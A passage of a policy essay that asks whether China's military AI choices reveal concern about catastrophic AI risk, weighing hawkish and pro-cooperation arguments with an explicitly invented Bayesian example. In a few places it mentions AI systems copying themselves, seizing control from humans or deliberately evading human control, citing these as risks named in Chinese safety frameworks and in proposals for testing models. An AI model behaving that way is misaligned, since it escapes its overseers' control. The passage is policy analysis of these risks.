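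The drafters listed much weaker remedies for this group of risks. They said that developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and that AI in key sectors such as government departments should have efficient emergency controls. Filtering data for bias would not stop an AI from copying itself, and the drafters did not explain how the emergency controls would work. The framework is also only guidance, as the law firm Haynes Boone notes in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

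TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre issued version 2.0 in September 2025. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. The new version is also non-binding but has more practical advice on loss of control, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The drafters wanted humans to "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

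Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese readers. The regulator released it during an annual cybersecurity week in China, although a UN meeting the following week would have given it a foreign audience. The first version had also already led to Chinese technical standards. A mainly Chinese audience would make the document better evidence of real concern than a speech to diplomats. But loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks it lists, and Sheehan and Singer find that censorship has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far.

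The other main document of 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), was more diplomatic. China published it that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It opens by presenting global solidarity as the way to make AI safe, reliable and controllable. That wording closely follows the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024).

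In his speech at the conference in July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi 2026), Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems and for measures against loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi did not mention weapons or armed forces in the speech.

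Chinese agencies issued two other documents at the conference, both mainly on civilian subjects. The first was an action plan on AI cooperation and development that lists eight areas, including data, computing power and governance (Xinhua, *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development*, 2026). The second was a proposal for common standards and safety measures for AI agents, which are software that can act independently (CADE, *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*, 2026).

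| Document | Issuer | On loss of control | On weapons and armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Chinese government | AI should always remain under human control | One sentence asking for a prudent and responsible attitude |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Unintended issues of control" | Nothing |
| Safety framework 1.0, September 2024 | TC260 | AI might try to seize control from humans | Misuse of AI to make weapons |
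| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Published at a conference in Shanghai | AI should be controllable | China had sent the UN a separate paper on military AI that April |
| Safety framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and the emergency response centre | Humans keep the final decision; one-click control | Terrorists' access to weapons knowledge |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Xi | Measures to forestall loss of control | Nothing |

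None of these is legally binding.

### Weapons that other people might make

The safety frameworks warn about weapons, mostly ones that criminals or terrorists might build. In the first version, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that "non-experts" need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It wanted developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training and to trace how customers use their systems. The second version added that extremists might use AI to retrieve knowledge about such weapons.

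This is a catastrophic AI risk from misuse, and China has good reason to take it seriously, but preventing it does not require any restraint from the PLA. A state with nuclear weapons benefits when others cannot make them, whatever it thinks about AI in its own command system.

The difference is clearest for cyber weapons. TC260 listed software that automatically finds and exploits vulnerabilities among the dangers of AI, while a PLA unit in Anhui was seeking a training range with functions for "intelligent attack". These positions are compatible if the danger is that the wrong people will have the tool, but harder to reconcile if the danger is that it will spread beyond its operators' control.

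A risk's inclusion in the framework also doesn't prove that anyone in Beijing fears AI. TC260 listed foreign export restrictions on chips and software among the "inherent safety risks" of AI systems. That entry reflects a grievance against the United States and would be there even if the drafters thought AI was perfectly safe.

### The same words for chatbots and weapons

The civilian and military texts share much of their vocabulary, partly because the same officials handle both. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry has seven documents on its *Artificial Intelligence Issues* page, only one of which is specifically about military AI. In November 2022, China submitted a general paper on AI ethics to the CCW. Xinhua (2022) reported that China's ambassador told the meeting AI should be "safe, reliable, controllable".

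The same phrases also move from civilian to military AI within a single speech. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) praised the Global AI Governance Initiative for putting people at the centre and developing AI for good, then applied the same principles to military AI. A civilian phrase in a military text may therefore show only that a diplomat reused it, not that the PLA has adopted the standard behind it.

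"Under human control" has the most consistent meaning across the civilian and military documents. The one-click control in version 2.0 of the safety framework is close to the requirement in China's 2022 weapons paper that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon. The military requirement is stricter because it applies "at any time", while the one-click control is for extreme situations. China's 2025 submission to the UN weakened the military requirement somewhat by asking for human control only of "relevant" weapon systems.

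The texts differ more over loss of human control. TC260 treats an AI that seeks power and escapes its operators as a danger in itself. The weapons ban that China proposed in 2022 would not class a weapon as unacceptable solely because it escapes human control.

"Controllable" is a vaguer word. Arcesati notes in the DigiChina forum that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) says that even "loss of control" had no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes between a machine departing from its rules and people losing the ability to manage it. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party has departed from its rules, but its operators can still switch it off.

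"Prudent" has different meanings in the civilian and military texts. TC260 headed its first principle "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety" and began it by encouraging development and innovation. For Chinese AI companies, this was partly a promise of light regulation. The military texts use "prudent and responsible" to call for restraint, especially by the major powers.

The civilian texts also balance control against economic growth, while the weapons texts balance it against defence. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China put "equal emphasis on development and security", so growth limits how far safety measures should go. On weapons, China warned in 2022 that too general a ban could undermine states' legitimate defence, and its November 2025 working paper for the CCW supported balancing "legitimate military security needs" with humanitarian concerns. That phrase covered conventional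 weapons in general, but the reasoning applies easily to AI, and each government would judge its own needs.

### Whether China's binding rules reach the PLA

China also has legally binding AI rules, which have mainly covered generative AI, model registration, content and data, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The most important are the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. Article 2 applies them to services for the public in mainland China and excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A PLA system that recommends targets is not a public service, so it falls outside the Measures even though they contain no explicit military exemption.

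This fits the way China divides authority. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, not to the ministries that regulate companies. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the commission to write separate rules for protecting military data. The State Council, China's cabinet, addressed its 2025 "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy to provincial governments and its own ministries. It wanted the technology to be "safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*), but the plan's priority fields were civilian ones such as science, industry and public services.

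The civilian rules can still affect the PLA indirectly, because the PLA uses commercial models. A company such as DeepSeek must follow the Interim Measures when it offers a chatbot to the public, and a PLA unit may later build on the same model. But a check for forbidden political content would not show whether the model can tell a missile launch from a satellite launch.

TC260 has itself described how a civilian flaw could reach a military system. In 2024 it warned that a foundation model's security flaws pass to the models other developers build from it. Version 2.0 applied the warning to open-source models, which anyone, including the PLA, can download and adapt. Sheehan and Singer call the proposed remedy, stronger assessment of such flaws, unsatisfying.

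### Military exemptions in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most comprehensive AI law in force, explicitly exempts systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2). A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must still follow the law for its civilian customers. EU lawmakers argued in the preamble that international law was the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention also excludes national defence.

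The United States has no comparable civilian law, but its government also treats civilian and national security AI separately. The Biden White House in 2024 and the Trump White House in 2025 each wrote rules for federal agencies' use of AI that excluded national security systems. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and a separate memorandum on AI in national security. A monthly digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree includes both.

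China and the United States have both accepted this division. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. The resolution applied only to the "non-military domain", and China joined the consensus.

The lack of military coverage in China's civilian documents is therefore normal and reveals very little about what China's leaders fear. The Global AI Governance Initiative includes a sentence on military AI, while European lawmakers excluded the subject from the AI Act. The main drawback of the Chinese texts is that they seldom state what they don't cover, so a foreign reader can easily misread a general call for human control as a rule that binds the PLA.

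The PLA's lack of public rules of its own is the more unusual gap, since some other governments have published theirs. The Pentagon has a public directive on autonomous weapons. In October 2024 the Biden administration released a framework that forbade agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI the same year.

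## How hawks and cooperation advocates weigh the record

Some of the best-known arguments about whether the United States should work with China on AI safety draw on the history of arms control, the incentives of a technological race or Chinese conduct on other subjects, and hardly use China's military record. Specialists on autonomous weapons know that record much better, but they usually write about the laws of war rather than catastrophic AI risk. Anyone who wants to use the military record to infer what Chinese leaders fear therefore has to combine the specialists' facts with conclusions from the debate over cooperation.

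### Writers who want the United States to stay ahead

Bill Drexel comes close to using China's diplomatic conduct as evidence in *Promethean Rivalry*, his 2025 report for CNAS. He complains of China's "diplomatic intransigence" and concludes that even near-equality in AI would be dangerous, because an uncooperative China would probably set off a race to the bottom in the rules for using AI. His argument about catastrophic risk depends more on China's weak safety culture than on its diplomacy. He compares a loss of control over AI agents to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread out of control and ended up hurting Russia.

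Drexel also writes that some developing countries fear that strict safety rules will hold them back, and that China has supported this view. If he is right, this supports the hawks' case, because a government that expected a catastrophe would have little reason to encourage other countries to distrust precautions.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, does not use the military record. It predates the Lima meeting and does not mention the UN weapons talks or the Political Declaration. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that falling a few months behind could leave it permanently weaker, so its fear and its urge to race grow together. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps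 two years, use some of that time to work on safety, and then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepts common rules.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) count even Chinese support for arms control as a bad sign. Their National Institute for Public Policy article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, accuses Beijing of intending to cheat. They argue that a treaty would slow only the United States, because the rule of law makes Americans obey treaties while the Communist Party can ignore them at home. They cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet nuclear arms control as precedents.

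Some hawks argue that China has a "strong preference for international arms control" on AI because it expects to gain from a treaty that only Americans would obey. The military record fits this argument poorly. A government with that expectation should have voted for the 2025 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, but China abstained. These hawks could answer that the ban China itself proposes is too narrow to slow anybody, but then it wouldn't put the United States at a disadvantage either.

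The most direct hawkish use of the military record is a 2018 analysis in Lawfare. It pointed out that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day that China's diplomats announced their support for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. It concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. The PLA's later requests and patents for drone swarms are consistent with that prediction, which did not address what Chinese leaders fear.

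Analysts can warn about Chinese military AI and still support talks. A report by CNAS (2023) studied how the United States could manage the risk that military AI leads to war with China. As Wang reported, it recommended both holding back China's military progress and negotiating to reduce risks.

### Writers who want to work with China

In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, use military AI to argue for cooperation. They describe three unofficial dialogues that Chinese and American experts held between October 2019 and October 2020. Allen reports that both teams wanted AI weapons to operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and worried that these systems fail in unexpected ways and act fast enough to escalate a conflict. He adds that the agreement reflected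 the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

Fu doubted that states could agree on a total ban and called the militarisation of AI "all but inevitable". A hawk could quote this as an admission that China never wanted much of a treaty. Fu's doubt could also explain China's narrow proposal more innocently, since a diplomat who thinks a broad ban is impossible has reason to ask for a smaller one. But the Chinese experts in these dialogues had a more useful idea. They suggested grading weapons on a five-level scale from semi-automated to fully automated, which could have covered the radar-hunting swarm that fits neither category in China's 2022 paper.

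Allen thought 2020 was a rare opportunity because most AI weapons were still immature. He expected armed forces to be less willing to give up AI once they had built it into their plans. Both countries have since gone much further in doing so, so by his reasoning an agreement is now harder to reach.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison relied on nuclear history in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They urged Biden and Xi to meet privately and tell each other how they personally assessed the risks of AI. They did not discuss China's position on autonomous weapons.

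Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doesn't use the military record either. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake and the two share methods for testing models. He would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. He considers trust unrealistic and unnecessary, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander similarly prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to a deal modelled on arms control.

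The case for these proposals would hold even if China's diplomats had been insincere about weapons. Aschenbrenner would keep his own proposals if the diplomats had been sincere, because he expects even frightened governments to race. He and Sheehan disagree about policy, but neither's position depends much on whether Beijing's stated concern is genuine.

The military record matters more to writers who make claims about what China wants. The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* (2024) credits China with the "desire" to help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) was more guarded. It found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied up with geopolitical competition. Unlike most advocates of talks, Sullivan relies on a military commitment. He calls the Lima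 statement significant because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing.

### The hawks' argument, step by step

The hawkish argument from the military record, reconstructed from several writers, has three steps:

1. A government's military choices reveal its priorities better than its speeches do, because restraint puts its own security at risk.
2. On military AI, China keeps its options open.
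3. Its statements about AI safety in civilian settings therefore deserve a discount.

The first step is mostly sound, though it works better for choices that involve a sacrifice than for refusals.

Gerald Mako's analysis for the Lieber Institute supports the second step. He calls China's stance "undeniably comfortable" and argues that a real move towards stricter rules would require outside pressure, which he doesn't expect. But he is writing about compliance with the laws of war and draws no conclusion about whether Chinese leaders fear an AI catastrophe.

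Hawks could strengthen this step by citing China's conduct in crises. In the op-ed that CSET summarises, Sam Bresnick notes both that Chinese defence experts fear uncontrollable escalation and that Beijing is reluctant to manage military crises responsibly with the United States. A government afraid that AI could start an accidental war would have good reason to want reliable communication with the other side. This evidence is more relevant than a UN vote, although China's agreement in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication weakens it somewhat.

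An observer who gives China's statements no weight as evidence of concern is left exactly as unsure as before hearing them. To show that Chinese leaders are unconcerned, a hawk needs separate evidence that a worried government would have behaved differently.

### Runaway models and battlefield weapons

Cooperation advocates can reply that rules for weapons and rules for advanced AI models address different dangers. Sheehan wants both countries to test whether models can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. A government could deeply fear such models and still see a drone that hunts radars as an ordinary weapon. This reply is also a reconstruction, since Sheehan doesn't defend China's weapons policy.

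The hawks' best answer is that both dangers come from the same technology and, in China, fall under the same ultimate authority. Drexel argues in the main text of CNAS (2025) that policymakers cannot deal with AI's role in war separately from its catastrophic risks. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) adds that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The PLA's use of DeepSeek's commercial models supports this. Some Chinese experts also link the two subjects. CISS, the research centre at Tsinghua University that Fu chaired, recommends confidence-building measures on military AI together with talks on frontier AI risks.

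This answer is convincing for command software but not for small weapons. An army reveals very little about its view of runaway AI by insisting on keeping its loitering munitions, but it reveals more if it lets a poorly understood model plan attacks. In nuclear command the two dangers are nearly the same, because a faulty AI warning could itself cause a catastrophe. The Lima statement and China's abstention on the 2025 nuclear resolution are therefore more directly relevant to catastrophic risk than its abstentions on autonomous weapons.

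### The American comparison

Advocates can also point out that the United States often makes the same choices. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* names China, Israel, Russia and the United States among the powers that refused to sign the A Coruña declaration. RSIS (2025) finds that Washington and Beijing are both opaque about AI's role in nuclear command.

Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily reporter whose article Geopolitechs translates, gives two reasons why both countries would decline to endorse the A Coruña text. Each worries that the other would break rules that nobody can verify, which he calls a prisoner's dilemma, and each considers the text too general to deal with the real dangers. A government could hold both views and still be very afraid of military AI.

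A hawk can answer that the resemblance is partial. Bode et al. (2023) find that China, Russia and the United States differ in how they develop autonomous weapons and take part in the CCW debate. The Pentagon has a public directive on autonomy in weapons, and the United States endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul as well as its own declaration.

The advocates' best response requires them to show only that great powers tend to refuse such texts for reasons unrelated to fear of AI. If that is true, an observer can learn little about China's leaders from its refusals. But the comparison with other powers is not positive evidence of Chinese concern, so at most it returns the observer to the view he held before considering the refusals.

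### What nuclear restraint proves

Kissinger and Allison describe how the United States and the Soviet Union found "islands of shared interests" while competing for superiority. The two governments informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, to reduce the risk of mistakes. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their citizens from fallout, and they worked together to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) argues that the United States and China need the same instinct for survival in dealing with AI.

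This history weakens an important part of the hawks' argument. At their peaks, the American and Soviet arsenals held more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them, yet leaders on both sides came to regard avoiding nuclear war as a basic duty. Their building programmes were therefore a very poor measure of how much they feared such a war, and the PLA's AI programmes could be a similarly poor measure of China's concern about catastrophic AI risk.

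Hawks have a good answer, and part of it comes from Kissinger and Allison themselves. They write that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They also concede that AI is digital and hard to observe, unlike nuclear weapons, which governments could count. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner adds that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because it left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheater who secretly built a few more gained almost nothing. He argues that no AI agreement would hold if a lead of a few months could be decisive, because a cheater would gain enormously.

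Aschenbrenner's argument is much stronger against limits on developing superintelligence than against the promises in China's military record. A state that broke the Lima commitment would make nuclear decisions slightly faster, but it would run a greater risk of destroying itself by mistake and would not gain a decisive lead. Advocates who rely on Cold War precedents should therefore look for limits where cheating brings little advantage, such as a rule that officers must check any AI warning against independent sensors. Success with such a rule would be weak evidence that a limit on the size of AI models could work, because cheating on a size limit would bring a larger advantage.

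The process that worked for nuclear weapons may also be too slow for the AI limits that advocates want. The 1946 American plan to put atomic weapons under a UN authority failed at once, and the Nonproliferation Treaty came more than two decades later. Kissinger and Allison want limits on AI before states build it into their defences.

### The cases side by side

For each case, the table gives the explanation each camp would prefer and a rival that fits about equally well. Many entries are reconstructions, because few writers discuss more than one or two of the cases.

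| Case | Hawks' explanation | Advocates' explanation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban only on weapons with all five characteristics | China wants credit for a ban that leaves its weapons alone | China wants a first legal limit on machines that escape control | The Party wants weapons that obey it |
| Abstentions on autonomous weapons, 2023–2025 | China avoids a treaty and leaves others to block it | China wants a treaty that binds every major power | Diplomats repeated a settled position |
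| Staying out of the Political Declaration | China wants freedom to build | China objected to rules written by its main rival | China thinks each state should set its own military ethics |
| Declining in Seoul, then agreeing in Lima | China accepted only what it could give up easily | China takes human control of nuclear weapons seriously | China saved the concession for Washington |
| Declining in A Coruña | China wants freedom to build | China prefers rules made through the UN | China expected others to break the rules |
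| Reported understanding in Shenzhen | Xi said something agreeable in private | Xi extended the Lima promise | Bessent took Xi's usual phrase for an agreement |
| Broad PLA investment in AI | Leaders who feared AI would hold back | China fears falling behind the United States | The PLA is preparing for a war over Taiwan |
| Civilian warnings about loss of control | China wants influence over global rules | Chinese leaders are increasingly worried | Safety policy follows China's economic needs |

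Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find that Chinese writing on military AI rejects universal ethics in favour of frameworks based on sovereignty, in which each state sets its own military ethics. This view would lead China to distrust a foreign text whatever it required. But it can't explain every refusal, because the final Declaration let each government decide how to apply most of its measures.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), the source for the last row, argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth as Beijing's view of its own technology and economy has changed. On their account, a safety document might reflect confidence that China can handle more rules. China's definition of an unacceptable weapon does not seem to follow this cycle, since it barely changed from 2018 to 2025. Military and civilian policy may therefore respond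 to different pressures, which makes it risky to infer one from the other.

Most of the rival explanations do not involve any view of catastrophic AI risk. A Chinese leader could have made nearly all of these choices whether or not they were worried about that risk. To settle their dispute, hawks and cooperation advocates would therefore have to agree on both the facts and how a worried government would have behaved.

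### An example with invented numbers

An observer could combine several cases by multiplying their likelihood ratios. The example below starts from even odds that China's leaders are concerned about catastrophic AI risk and uses three cases: the Lima statement, China's refusal to endorse the Political Declaration, and the narrow weapons ban. All the probabilities are invented. In each cell, the first number is the chance that concerned leaders would have acted as China did, and the second is the chance that unconcerned leaders would have.

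| | Middle estimate | Hawk's estimate | Middle estimate, kinder view of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to the Lima sentence | 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29 | 0.95 ÷ 0.9 = 1.06 | 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29 |
| Declining the Declaration | 0.85 ÷ 0.95 = 0.89 | 0.7 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74 | 0.85 ÷ 0.95 = 0.89 |
| Proposing only a narrow ban | 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67 | 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44 | 0.85 ÷ 0.9 = 0.94 |
| Product, before rounding the ratios | 0.77 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
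| Belief that the leaders are concerned | 43% | 26% | 52% |

On the middle estimate, the Lima case somewhat raises the probability that China is concerned, but the other two cases lower it by more. The three likelihood ratios multiply to 0.77, which turns even odds into a probability of about 43%. The hawk ends at about 26% because he thinks almost any government would have agreed to the Lima sentence, and a concerned one would have been more likely to endorse the Declaration and propose a wider ban.

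The last column differs from the middle estimate only in the chance that concerned leaders would propose so narrow a ban, which is 0.85 instead of 0.6. This change moves the result from 43% to 52%, from slight doubt to slight belief, without any new evidence about China.

The figure therefore depends heavily on how wide a ban a worried government would have proposed. A cooperation advocate can argue for the higher figure by saying that worried leaders would not give up useful weapons while the United States kept its own. Such leaders would focus the ban on machines that evolve beyond human expectations and cannot be stopped, as China's list does.

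China could have covered accurate runaway weapons, while giving up almost nothing of military value, by leaving out the requirement that they also kill indiscriminately. The European proposal of 2022 left it out. Fear of losing useful weapons therefore doesn't explain China's extra condition. Perhaps the drafters never considered an accurate runaway weapon, and later diplomats kept the old wording out of habit. An advocate who finds this likely can keep a figure near 0.85, while one who doesn't should move towards the hawk's figure.

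### Positions that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cases are independent given whether the leaders are concerned. China's refusal of the Declaration and its narrow ban are probably not independent, because a wish for freedom of action could explain both. Multiplying their ratios would then count that wish twice.

A doctor would make the same mistake if she counted a fever and a hot forehead as two separate symptoms, because she should already expect a patient with a fever to have a hot forehead.

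Suppose, as an extreme case, that any government wanting enough freedom to propose such a narrow ban would certainly decline the Declaration too. Anyone who already knew about the ban would then learn nothing from the refusal. Only the ratios for Lima and the ban should enter the calculation, with these results:

| | Treating all three cases as independent | Letting the ban account for the refusal |
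|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 43% | 46% |
| Hawk's estimate | 26% | 32% |
| Middle estimate, kinder view of the ban | 52% | 55% |

Hawks and cooperation advocates are probably each partly right, because dislike of American authorship may have contributed to China's refusal to endorse the Declaration but cannot explain the narrow ban.

The error grows as an observer adds more cases. Earlier examples used ratios of about 0.67 for China's refusal in Seoul and 0.875 for its refusal in A Coruña. Applying both to the middle estimate would lower it from 43% to 31%. But if the same wish for freedom lay behind all the refusals, most of that drop would come from counting that wish more than once. A hawk who lists a dozen refusals may therefore have much less evidence than a dozen independent refusals would provide.

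Advocates can make the same mistake with friendly statements. China endorsed human control in the Lima sentence, Xi's remark in Shenzhen and its papers at the UN. If Chinese diplomats repeat that principle whenever AI comes up, each repetition adds little evidence. An advocate should count the habit once and give separate weight only to something the habit doesn't explain, such as the year of negotiation before Lima.

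A choice between limiting AI risk and keeping military freedom of action would be better evidence of China's concern about catastrophic risk. One such choice is whether to accept a binding version of China's own principle that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

### Where each side starts

Hardly anyone in the dispute starts from the even odds used in the example. With the middle estimate's product of 0.77, someone who starts 80% confident that China's leaders are concerned ends at about 75%, and someone who starts at 20% ends at about 16%. They still disagree almost as much as before.

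Those starting beliefs come mostly from outside the military record. CNAS based its 2023 warning on Beijing's history of rushing into disaster. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Party's intentions but points to its repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. The Carnegie Endowment started from China's domestic debate, where it saw more concrete discussion of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Scott Singer, one of the Carnegie researchers, has also made the case for cooperation in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, written with Christina Knight (Knight and Singer, 2026). None of these starting points is unreasonable, but they concern different things. Repression at home is evidence about how a government treats people, and a repressive government can still fear its own AI systems.

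Sheehan suggests long technical conversations as another source of evidence. He writes that American officials cannot take their counterparts' word that they treat a risk "very seriously", but that such conversations often make clear whether the other side has thought hard about it. An official who can explain how his government tests models for attempts to evade control, and what it does when a model fails, is more believable than one who repeats that AI must stay under human control. Sheehan would not loosen American chip controls in exchange for these talks, because he thinks safety work done as a concession will not succeed, and he would walk away if looser controls were all Chinese officials wanted. If they kept talking without that reward, it would itself be evidence of concern, because the wish for military freedom that complicates the treaty record would not explain it.
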